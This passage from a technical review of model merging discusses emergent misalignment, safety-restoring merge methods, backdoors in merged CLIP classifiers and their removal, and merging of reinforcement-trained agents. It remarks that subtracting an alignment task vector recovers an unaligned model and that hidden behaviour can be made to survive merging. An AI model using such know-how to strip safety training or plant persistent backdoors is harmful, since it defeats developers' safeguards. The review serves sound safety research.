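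The original model named no secret words when only the missing part, which lies outside the plane, was added to it. Gradually adding that part to the projection raised the score almost linearly, from 9.7% to the joint oracle's 23.7%. The missing part therefore contributes to the ability only in combination with what the parents had learned.

The projection argument shows that no weighted merge can reproduce the joint oracle's weights. A merge could still match its performance, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Retraining the joint oracle with a different random seed would help to test this. If the second oracle's task vector also lay far from the first, much of the missing 63% to 70% would reflect chance differences between training runs. None of the merges Zhou and Rodolà tried got much beyond half the joint score, which is stronger evidence that merging can't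 match the oracle's performance.

The amount of training data may explain part of the joint oracle's lead over its parents. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles improved with more data and with more varied data, and the joint oracle's data was both larger and more varied than either parent's. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles are also difficult to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden states and answer from that. Zhou and Rodolà left out prompts on which the untrained model already revealed the word, which should remove at least the easiest cases.

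Their abstract states that merging "cannot create" an ability of this kind, which is too strong, because the best merge scored 12.6%, about three points above the better parent. The experiment also concerns a useful skill in one family of oracles, so it does not show that merging two harmless copies will never produce a harmful disposition. It is still a clear case of behaviour that joint training produces and merging does not. As suggested for conflicting preferences, this may be because training on both tasks at once can reinforce solutions that neither task alone would favour.

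### How general emergent misalignment is

The merging results all depend on ancestors and training data that produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code under both seeds.

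Bad medical advice had a much wider effect than insecure code did, raising misalignment on the same test in all twelve models. However, the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training, so it is harder to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. On TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, seven of the twelve got worse. The merging experiments used medical and financial advice, so the rarity of the effect after insecure code is not an objection to them.

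Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training, and that stopping early avoided it while keeping on average 93% of the coding behaviour. A disposition that appears early can still be the first to fade in a merge. After medical training the misalignment appeared early, on average 39% of the way through, but it faded first when Zhou and Rodolà diluted the medical copies. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a dependable remedy even for insecure code.

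Researchers also dispute how sensitive the effect is to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment with one of the combinations Zhou and Rodolà used, Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. Forty examples of safe advice, with answers considerably longer than the risky ones, seemed to undo the misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths. A benign merging partner might similarly suppress misaligned answers by changing their length or style. However, the random partner, which had no style of its own to pass on, also weakened the broad misalignment.

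The test itself is a more serious problem for the merging results. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and separately measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average change per model ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. This need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because their correlation with size comes mainly from models above 200 billion weights, and the largest model here had 70 billion.

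Domingues and colleagues also gave every fine-tuned model the usual eight questions. The resulting rate tracked the overall amount of misalignment well but did not predict its kind well. After training on insecure code, the average rate across the eight models was zero, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. The eight questions were worst at predicting deception.

Zhou and Rodolà's 1% comes from eight questions of this sort. Openly malicious answers had almost disappeared from the merged models, but the same models could still have been more deceptive than their ancestor. The 83% to 96% that survived when both copies were misaligned has a similar weakness, since two copies with equal rates may be misaligned in different ways, and a merge could preserve the rate while changing the mix of behaviours. Measuring the eight behaviours separately before and after each merge would settle both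 points. Repeating the merges with fully fine-tuned copies would also be useful, because Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which leave parts of the network untouched.

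## Merging a safe copy with an unsafe one

The benign partners that Zhou and Rodolà used had learned unrelated tasks and weakened the harmful copies mostly by diluting them. Developers often have a different problem. They want to add a specialist copy's expertise to a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, but the specialist refuses less reliably. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tried several popular rules for such merges and found that the merged models inherited the specialists' misalignment along with their expertise.

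The usual rules offer no protection against this, because developers either fix the mixing weights in advance or tune them for accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues therefore added safety to the tuning. They first generated artificial data of two kinds, harmful requests with suitable refusals and questions from the specialists' fields. They then gave both kinds to merging methods that choose the mixing weights by testing them on data. In simplified form, these methods look for the numbers α₁, …, αₙ that minimise

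L_field(θ) + L_safety(θ), where θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ.

The resulting models did well on both expertise and safety. But the tuning changes only the mixing weights, so it works only if some weighted sum of the task vectors produces a model that is both safe and skilled.

These experiments, like most of those below, measure behaviour on tests, not values.

### Whether safe models can merge into an unsafe one

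Hammoud and colleagues showed that misalignment spreads from a misaligned model to the merged one, but later papers sometimes cite them for the stronger claim that merging only safe models also produces it. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *AlignMerge* that the merges came out highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe". Their next sentence says that a single misaligned expert can dominate the merged model, which is much closer to the original finding.

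If misalignment only spreads from an unsafe copy, a developer can prevent it by testing every copy before the merge, but those tests are not enough if merging safe copies can also produce an unsafe model.

The stronger claim would also need a different explanation. Since averaging weights roughly averages the copies' outputs, merging two copies that both strongly favour refusing a request should produce a model that favours refusing it too. An unsafe result would have to come from the interaction between the task vectors, or from requests that the safety tests missed. Both are possible, but the experiments in *AlignMerge* don't demonstrate either, because the specialist models were already more toxic than the model they were merged into.

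### Averaging a copy with its predecessor

Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and then gave it harmful prompts from the DirectHarm test. A second model, Llama-Guard, flagged 27.8% of the answers as unsafe, up from 5.0% before the fine-tuning.

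*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn et al., 2025) proposes the simplest remedy, averaging the fine-tuned copy with the aligned model it came from, which requires no extra safety data. The merge just shrinks the copy's task vector, so it helps only if the harm shrinks faster than the new skill.

Djuhera and colleagues included this method as a baseline when they tested their own, SafeMERGE. The table shows results for four models that they fine-tuned on mathematics. Each cell gives mathematics accuracy, then the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, both in percent.

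| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Averaged with predecessor | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

On Llama-3.1, averaging kept 74% of the gain in mathematics but only 13% of the rise in unsafe answers. On Qwen-2.5, the two shares were nearly equal, at 50% and 44%. Djuhera and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models on medical questions, for eight cases in all. On DirectHarm, averaging removed a larger share of the rise in unsafe answers than of the gain in skill in all eight. On HexPhi, a second set of harmful prompts, it did so in five. In one of the other three, the medical copy of Qwen-2, averaging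 raised the share of unsafe answers from 13.2% to 14.5%.

The broad misalignment described in the previous section was also a side effect of training, and it too faded before the narrow behaviour that the training had taught directly.

### Replacing only the layers that fail a test

Averaging with the predecessor weakens every layer of the fine-tuned copy, including layers that did nothing to its safety. SafeMERGE changes only some of them, and it uses a different partner, a copy of the aligned model that Djuhera and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests. Between 100 and 2,500 examples were enough for this training, and the same safe copy can repair many fine-tuned ones. Both copies are adapters, and the method has three steps:

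1. For each layer, subtract the weights of the original untuned model from those of the aligned model. The difference, V, stands for what alignment training changed.
2. Multiply the fine-tuned adapter's change ΔW by VVᵀ/‖V‖, which keeps mainly the part of ΔW that lies along the directions in V. Then compute ρ, the cosine between ΔW and this product.
3. If ρ is below a threshold, replace the layer's change by αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where α is the fine-tuned copy's share. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

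The best thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8. With these settings, the method merged 28 adapter layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models.

A small example shows what the cosine measures. Suppose that a layer has two weights and alignment training changed only the first, so that V = (1, 0). For the fine-tuning change ΔW = (3, 4), the product is (3, 0), and

ρ = (3 · 3 + 4 · 0)/(5 · 3) = 0.6.

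With a threshold of 0.7, the method would merge this layer. Djuhera and colleagues say a layer fails when its change is sufficiently perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. But in their formula, only being perpendicular lowers the score. Reversing ΔW also reverses the product, so the cosine stays the same. The change (−4, 3) mostly undoes what alignment training did to the first weight, yet it scores 0.8 and passes. So the test detects changes outside the directions of alignment training, but not changes that reverse it.

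On three of the four models in the table, SafeMERGE brought the share of unsafe answers below its level before any fine-tuning, with almost no loss of mathematical skill. Djuhera and colleagues got much worse results when they selected layers by the size of the change instead of its direction. Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1% and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe, probably because the layers that change most also hold the new skill.

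Using other merging rules in the third step brought no clear benefit. DARE did about as well as the weighted average, while TIES worked for Llama-2 on mathematics but failed on both Qwen models. Scores on general knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed under SafeMERGE, so the merged models had not started refusing everything. However, those tests do not include harmless questions that look dangerous, so they don't measure whether the models wrongly refuse them.

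### Penalising movement in the directions that matter for safety

Roy and colleagues object that SafeMERGE makes a separate decision for each layer and has no overall description of which weights matter for safety. Their own method, AlignMerge, looks for a single change δ to an instruction-tuned base model. It chooses the δ with the smallest total penalty, and the total has three parts:

1. The first part is the distance from δ to the task vectors of the models in the merge. It counts a change in a weight more heavily if the model's output is sensitive to that weight. Roy and colleagues measure this with the Fisher information, which describes how quickly the output probabilities shift as the weights move.
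2. The second part penalises movement in the directions to which the model's answers on safety prompts are most sensitive.
3. The third part applies only if an overall alignment score falls below a set fraction of the base model's score.

The first two parts have a simple solution when there is only one direction to consider. Let t be the weighted mean of the task vectors in that direction, g its sensitivity for ordinary tasks and a its sensitivity for safety. Minimising

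g(δ − t)² + βaδ²,

where β sets the strength of the safety penalty, gives

δ = gt/(g + βa).

If a = 0, then δ = t and the merge is an ordinary weighted average. If g = 1, β = 1 and a = 4, the merge keeps only a fifth of the change.

The alignment score in the third part, called AQI, measures how cleanly the model's hidden states separate safe from unsafe content, rather than how the model behaves. Roy and colleagues also counted toxic outputs, which is a fairer measure here because the method does not optimise it directly. The table gives their results on LLaMA-3 8B.

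| Model or merging rule | Toxic outputs | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned base | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Averaging | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 21.9% | 79.0 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 78.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the safety penalty | 14.7% | 79.1 |

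Plain averaging did little for safety here, even though one of the merged models was safety-trained. If toxicity averaged across models, an equal mix of that model and the two specialists would produce toxic output 18.7% of the time, but the merged model did so 22.7% of the time. This fits the idea that one unsafe model can make the whole merge unsafe. AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained model's toxicity and almost matched the better specialist's reasoning. Averaged over four other model families, it produced toxic output 8.9% of the time, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging.

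The formula does not make it obvious why AlignMerge does so well. The safety penalty pulls the merge back towards the base model, whose outputs were toxic 18.4% of the time, and limits safety improvements as much as safety losses. The third part does not apply once the merge is about as aligned as the base. Only the first part pulls the merge towards the safety-trained model, helped by a rule that gives better-aligned models a larger share. Yet removing the safety penalty raised toxicity from 8.3% to 14.7%. An interaction between the three parts may explain this, but an independent replication would be useful.

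The scores Roy and colleagues report for two earlier methods, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign, may not represent those methods as they were designed. Their paper describes SafeMERGE as comparing the fine-tuned copy's changes with the safe copy's and switching each layer entirely to one or the other, but the published method does neither. It also attributes the MergeAlign baseline to Hammoud and colleagues, although a separate method of that name combines the task vector of a specialist model with that of a general aligned model.

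### Mixing an aligned model with its untuned ancestor

Averaging a model with its predecessor can also destroy safety if the predecessor had no safety training. One good reason to try such a merge is that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, tends to make models overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with their untuned ancestors to reverse this. On a difficult knowledge test, an equal mix of the two versions of Gemma-3-12B cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%.

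The safety tests covered mixtures in steps of 10% for two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen measures safety with respect to toxic language, so higher scores are better. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so lower scores are better. The last column gives Gemma's accuracy in following precise instructions.

| Share of the tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP | Gemma, instructions |
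|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 77.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 47.5 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 20.9 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 19.4 |

Mixing in 10% of the ancestor removed most of the toxicity safety that tuning had added. Gemma lost 65% of its gain on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost all of its. But Gemma kept 98% of its gain in following instructions, so a developer who checked only usefulness would have seen almost no difference between the tuned model and this mixture.

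Such a sudden drop is suspicious. The other measures change gradually, and Hu and colleagues tested no mixtures between 90% and 100%, so we can't tell from the table whether safety really collapses there or the test is somehow biased towards the fully tuned models. Gemma's score is also exactly 43.2 for the ancestor and for the three mixtures with the smallest tuned share. That looks like the floor of the test rather than a precise measure of toxicity. The models may be giving the same answer to every question.

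The hazardous-knowledge scores stayed flat because WMDP tests what a model knows, and both models have that knowledge from pretraining. Merging preserves it for the same reason it preserved misalignment that two copies shared. WMDP does not measure whether a model would share the knowledge when asked.

Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture is inherently at least as safe as the untuned ancestor, which anyone can already download, but their results do not quite support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the ancestor on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and every Gemma mixture scored above both of its parents on WMDP. The differences are small and may be noise, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that a mixture's scores will fall between those of its parents.

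### Why the results point both ways

These studies use much the same arithmetic, but some merges restore safety and others remove it. The difference depends partly on whether the common ancestor was already aligned. In the experiments on restoring safety, it was, so its refusals were part of θ₀ and every copy inherited them except where fine-tuning had damaged them. When Hu and colleagues used the untuned model as the ancestor, the safety training was entirely in the tuned model's task vector, and merging with any model that lacked this training diluted it.

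The same reasoning applies to specialist models. A chemistry model trained directly from an untuned ancestor has learned nothing harmful, but it hasn't learned to refuse either, so merging it with an aligned assistant weakens the assistant's refusals. If the chemistry model is trained from the aligned assistant instead, the two share most of their safety training, and merging them puts much less of it at risk. The copies merged for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all came from models that already followed instructions, which may be why those merges changed Llama-3's rate of safe replies by only about two points under the rules compared earlier.

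The partner's own training matters as well. A partner can merely lack a harmful behaviour, or its training can have pushed against it. Suppose that an aligned ancestor answers 10% of harmful requests, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.2, and that fine-tuning adds 4 to the log-odds of one copy, which then answers 86%. If the effects of the task vectors simply add, equal merges with different partners give these results:

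| Partner | Log-odds in the merge | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A copy whose training left refusals unchanged | −2.2 + 2 = −0.2 | 45% |
| A copy whose training lowered the log-odds by 4 | −2.2 + 2 − 2 = −2.2 | 10% |
| The same copy, if the unsafe change were three times as large | −2.2 + 6 − 2 = 1.8 | 86% |

The first partner dilutes the harmful change, while the second cancels it. Giving the first partner 80% of the merge would bring the rate down to 20%, but no share could bring it below the ancestor's 10%. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar contrast. Averaging the mathematics copy of Qwen-2 with its predecessor left unsafe answers at 17.4%, near the predecessor's level, while SafeMERGE, which uses a partner trained to refuse, reduced them to 8.2%. SafeMERGE also chooses which layers to merge, so the choice of partner may not explain the whole difference.

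The last row shows why the size of the task vectors matters even when the mixing weights are equal. Specialists often go through long continued pretraining, which can change the model's weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Safety training usually changes the weights by only a small amount relative to their size, according to earlier work that Roy and colleagues summarise. A plain average of a heavily trained specialist and a lightly trained safe copy may therefore behave much more like the specialist.

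This simple model does not explain the large drop in safety that Hu and colleagues measured. If an untuned ancestor answered 90% of harmful requests and tuning reduced that to 10%, a 10% share of the ancestor would raise the rate only to about 15%. If Hu and colleagues' result holds up, either safety depends on the weights much less linearly than the other skills do, or the trained refusals hold by only a small margin.

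Choosing the strength of the correction is also difficult. Song and Zheng note that strong subtraction of an unwanted behaviour often harms fluency and performance, while cautious merging may leave safety problems in place. They also point out that subtracting the alignment task vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned one.

### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

All the safety scores so far come from prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour directly. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when someone unknowingly includes backdoored copies in a merge of CLIP-based image classifiers. These copies classify ordinary images correctly but give one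 fixed wrong answer when the trigger is present.

Yang, Tang and colleagues merged two backdoored copies, both trained on satellite images, with four clean copies that had learned other tasks. Even with the best merging method they tested, the trigger still worked on more than 70% of the images in the backdoored copies' tasks, and on more than 35% across all six tasks. On the clean copies' tasks, the merged model also made more errors on triggered images than the clean copies had. They suggest that the backdoor is partly stored in weights that all the tasks use.

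The clean models lacked the behaviour but had not been trained to resist the trigger. Merging with four of them may fail to remove the behaviour if the original training gave the triggered answer a much higher score than it needed to beat the alternatives. Other research has shown that some hidden behaviour can be made to survive merging.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also developed a defence that does not require knowing the trigger. It searches for a small artificial change to the input that disrupts the merged model's answers, finds the weights most sensitive to this change, and resets them to the common ancestor's values. It also resets weights where the tasks interfere with one another. Compared with existing merging methods, this lowered the trigger's success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about 1%. The success rates had been above 70%, so the trigger still worked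 most of the time.

Subtraction works much better when the defender knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP model a little further on 2,000 images that contained the trigger. This strengthened the backdoor, and the change in the weights gave an estimate of the backdoor's task vector. They then subtracted a multiple of that vector from the backdoored model, choosing the multiple by testing several values. In one ImageNet test, the trigger's success rate fell from 93.6% to 2.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, subtraction removed about 99% of the backdoor and preserved about 96% of ordinary accuracy.

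Removing the backdoor had far fewer side effects than subtracting personality traits, which also damaged the models' conversational ability. This is probably because the trigger divides the inputs into two separate groups. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the backdoor's vector had little effect on ordinary images and that the rest of the fine-tuning had little effect on triggered ones, so removing the backdoor's vector barely disturbs the rest. A trait such as agreeableness affects nearly every reply, so there is no separate group of inputs on which to isolate it.

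The estimated vector also worked on other affected models with the same kind of trigger but different training images. When the trigger was unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a substitute from the affected model and subtracted the vector it produced. This removed the backdoors and preserved more than 90% of ordinary accuracy. Both studies used fixed visual triggers in image models. In a language model, the trigger might be a topic or a type of user, and collecting 2,000 examples of something so loosely defined would be much harder.

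## Agents trained by trial and error in different environments

A language-model agent works towards a goal by repeatedly writing a command, such as a web search or a call to a program, reading the result and deciding what to write next. If one copy practises on programming tasks and another on the web, each gathers experience that the other lacks. Of existing experiments, merging such agents comes closest to combining the separate experience of several copies. The copies trained on different preference rewards also learned from scores, but on single answers rather than long series of actions.

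Merging also lets developers train agents in one environment at a time, whereas joint training by trial and error needs all the environments running at once.

### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Training on examples makes a fixed set of texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. One common method gives attempt i the advantage

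Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (mean reward of the other attempts).

If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change.

Training by trial and error tends to produce short task vectors. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, measured the length of the weight change after training on mathematics and found 6.5 for a model trained on given solutions, 2.36 for one trained on its own successful solutions, and 0.78 for one trained by reinforcement learning. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own text, so learning from it takes smaller changes to the weights. The training signal also weakens as the model succeeds more often. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average size of the advantage is about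 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when half succeed and 0.02 when 99% do.

Reinforcement learning also leaves more weights unchanged than training on examples does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes, and *The Path Not Taken* (2025) confirmed the difference with a count that allows for rounding. But rounding also causes much of it, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). In the usual 16-bit number format, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that means any change below about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often makes changes smaller than this, so a weight may stay the same even though training pushed on it.

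Ren and colleagues merged pairs of models trained on five tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. With TIES, models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7% of their average score, compared with 19% for models trained on examples. With plain averaging, the losses were 17% and 22%. The paper reports an average score of 61.5 before merging for the models trained on examples, but their five scores average 65.1, so their losses should apparently be 23% with TIES and 26% with plain averaging. Agents trained by trial and error may therefore suffer less interference, but plain averaging still lowers their scores considerably.

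### Coding, tool-use and memory agents

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that cost in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They merged three public agents that different groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. One writes programs and tests for them, one calls software functions, and one answers questions about very long texts. Yuan and colleagues counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. The last row of the table shows how many changes would be unique if each agent's changes were scattered independently.

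| | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all weights that the agent changed | 3.2% | 46.2% | 54.3% |
| Share of these that no other agent changed | 6.3% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| The same share if changes were independent | 25% | 44% | 52% |

The agents' changes overlap more than chance would predict, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as often disjoint. Rounding may contribute to the overlap, because it depends on the size of the ancestor's weights, which all three agents share.

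When Yuan and colleagues added only an agent's unique weight changes to the ancestor, it improved considerably in that agent's field and lost almost nothing in the others. Much of the improvement disappeared when those changes were scaled to a third of their strength, as they would be in an average of three agents. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. Unlike interference, it occurs even when the other agents never changed the weights involved.

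TIES can still dilute large changes, even though it leaves zeros out of its averages to avoid this, because it keeps the same share of entries from every task vector. If it keeps 20% from an agent that changed only 3.2% of its weights, most of the kept entries are negligible but can still count in the average. For example, averaging a change of 0.4 with one of 0.000001 gives about 0.2.

Their own method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), sorts the weights by how many agents changed them:

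1. If no agent changed a weight, it keeps the ancestor's value.
2. If one agent changed it, the change goes in at full strength.
3. If several agents changed it, the mean of their changes goes in.

In the three-weight example from the first section, RAM gives changes of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.4. It preserves the third change, which only one copy made, but nearly cancels the first, on which the copies disagree, exactly as averaging does.

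A variant, RAM+, enlarges the unique changes to make up for losses in the shared ones. Suppose an agent's improvement is the sum of a shared part S and a unique part U, and that averaging reduces the shared part to (1 − r)S. Multiplying the unique part by λ restores the total if

(1 − r)S + λU = S + U, or λ = 1 + r · S/U.

S and U are unknown, so Yuan and colleagues assume that every changed weight contributes equally and replace S/U with the ratio of shared to unique weights, capped at 2. With r = 0.1, λ is 1.20 for the coding agent, 1.15 for the tool agent and 1.11 for the memory agent. Without the cap, the coding agent's λ would be about 2.5.

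The main comparison uses four tests per field, and an appendix gives a fuller set. The table shows average scores in percent, where "DARE" means DARE combined with task arithmetic.

| Tests | Ancestor | Specialist | Task arithmetic | DARE | RAM | RAM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 4 selected | 32.3 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Coding, all 16 | 41.1 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
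| Tool use, 4 selected | 55.2 | 73.6 | 61.6 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Tool use, all 13 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Memory, 4 selected | 58.6 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| Memory, all 13 | 50.1 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the merged agent surpasses the specialists, which is true of RAM+ on the selected tests. On the full sets, every specialist scores slightly higher than RAM+ in its own field. One of the most striking wins for RAM+ is 70.8% against the tool agent's 58.3%, but scores on that test come in steps of one twenty-fourth, so the gap is probably three questions. The appendix gives RAM+ only 66.7% on what appears to be the same test.

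The finding that RAM lost little holds up. On the full sets, it kept between 87% and 98% of each specialist's gain over the ancestor, while task arithmetic kept between 57% and 76%. The coding figures are weaker evidence about dilution than the others, because the coding agent's unique changes make up only 0.2% of the model's weights. The memory agent also matched the coding specialist on the four selected coding tests, so some of the merged agent's programming skill may come from the memory agent.

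### Merging against joint reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues had no jointly trained agent for comparison. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which hidden tests check whether an agent has completed a task. All the agents were adapters for Qwen3-8B. One specialist trained on the easiest tasks, a second on harder ones, and the joint agent on both. The specialists therefore differed in task difficulty but shared one environment.

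| Agent | Tasks solved, of 168 | Mean share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 11 | – |
| Specialist, easiest tasks | 21 | 0.379 |
| Specialist, harder tasks | 23 | 0.523 |
| Joint training | 27 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 0.459 |

McClendon reports no significant difference in tasks solved in any pairwise comparison of trained agents, but this is weak evidence that the agents are equally good. The significance test uses only tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. For joint training and RAM+ there were 27 such tasks, which split 14 to 13. The split would have had to reach 20 to 7, a difference of 13 tasks, to be significant at the usual threshold. Joint training solved only 16 more tasks than the ancestor, so a merge could have lost 11 of those and still counted as "indistinguishable". A rough 95% interval for the true difference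 runs from about 5.5 points in favour of the merge to 6.7 points in favour of joint training. This interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, since McClendon trained each agent only once.

The share of hidden tests passed gives partial credit and uses all 168 tasks. On this measure, joint training was significantly better than both merges (p = 0.005 or less), and so was the specialist in harder tasks. McClendon writes that both specialists beat the merges, but the other specialist scored lower than either merge. Both merges scored close to 0.451, the mean of the two specialists' scores.

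McClendon warns against reading too much into this, partly because the ranking of the merges and the harder-task specialist reverses between the two measures. Caution is reasonable with only one run per agent. But the share of tests passed is also the reward the agents were trained on, so it is hard to dismiss as a secondary measure. The best interpretation is that merging lost some of what joint training achieved, and that the count of solved tasks is too coarse to show the loss.

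McClendon also compared the specialists' task vectors. They overlapped in location by about 65%, meaning that both specialists had changed many of the same weights, but their directions were almost independent, with a cosine between 0.06 and 0.10. Where both had changed a weight, they had moved it the same way 51.9% of the time. These figures describe the same weak alignment. If the changes are normally distributed, a cosine of 0.06 implies agreement in

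1/2 + arcsin(0.06)/π = 51.9%

of cases. The alignment is small but real, since random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001. It also grew during training, from 0.002 after the first round to 0.103 after the ninth. For comparison, one specialist's task vectors at two points in its own training had a cosine of about 0.8.

This geometry is a problem for RAM, which uses the location of changes to determine what the agents have in common. If two agents change the same weight for unrelated reasons, RAM averages the changes and so halves each one. TIES compares the signs of the changes, but these provide little information when they agree no more often than chance. McClendon attributes the merging rules' similar performance to this, though a sample of this size could have hidden a moderate difference between them.

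The 65% is not directly comparable to the percentages from Yuan and colleagues. An adapter's change is the product of two small matrices and spreads over nearly every weight in the layers it modifies, so the method itself produces a large overlap. Yuan and colleagues counted changed weights, which does not show whether agents with fully trained weights are as independent in direction as adapter-trained agents.

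### Search agents and pooled training

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used copies that work in different environments in *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*. One searches the web, one reads long documents, and one queries a fixed knowledge base built from Wikipedia. But each agent learned from 4,500 recorded runs, not by trial and error. They compared 26 merging methods with training one agent on all the recordings.

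The best merging method overall was RegMean++, which uses a small sample of unlabelled inputs to bring each layer's output close to the specialists' outputs. For a single input feature, the merged weight is an average of the specialists' weights, w₁ and w₂, weighted by the feature's mean square on each specialist's inputs. If the mean square is 4 for the first specialist and 1 for the second, the merged weight is (4w₁ + w₂)/5. Each specialist therefore has more influence on the features that its own work uses.

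The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think with all weights trained. The first two columns show average accuracies, and the third shows the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on one of three knowledge-base tests. The last two show results on mathematics and programming, which no agent had trained on.

| Agent | Web | Documents | Knowledge base | Mathematics | Programming |
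|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | – | – | – | 81.9 | 57.1 |
| Web specialist | 35.7 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 54.1 |
| Document specialist | 36.5 | 73.0 | 50.8 | 85.0 | 60.5 |
| Knowledge-base specialist | 12.7 | 38.0 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 59.6 |
| Pooled training | 42.0 | 73.4 | 58.8 | 80.2 | 55.3 |
| Averaging | 35.9 | 72.4 | 38.2 | 83.8 | 61.4 |
| TIES | 33.5 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| RegMean++ | 34.2 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 58.1 |

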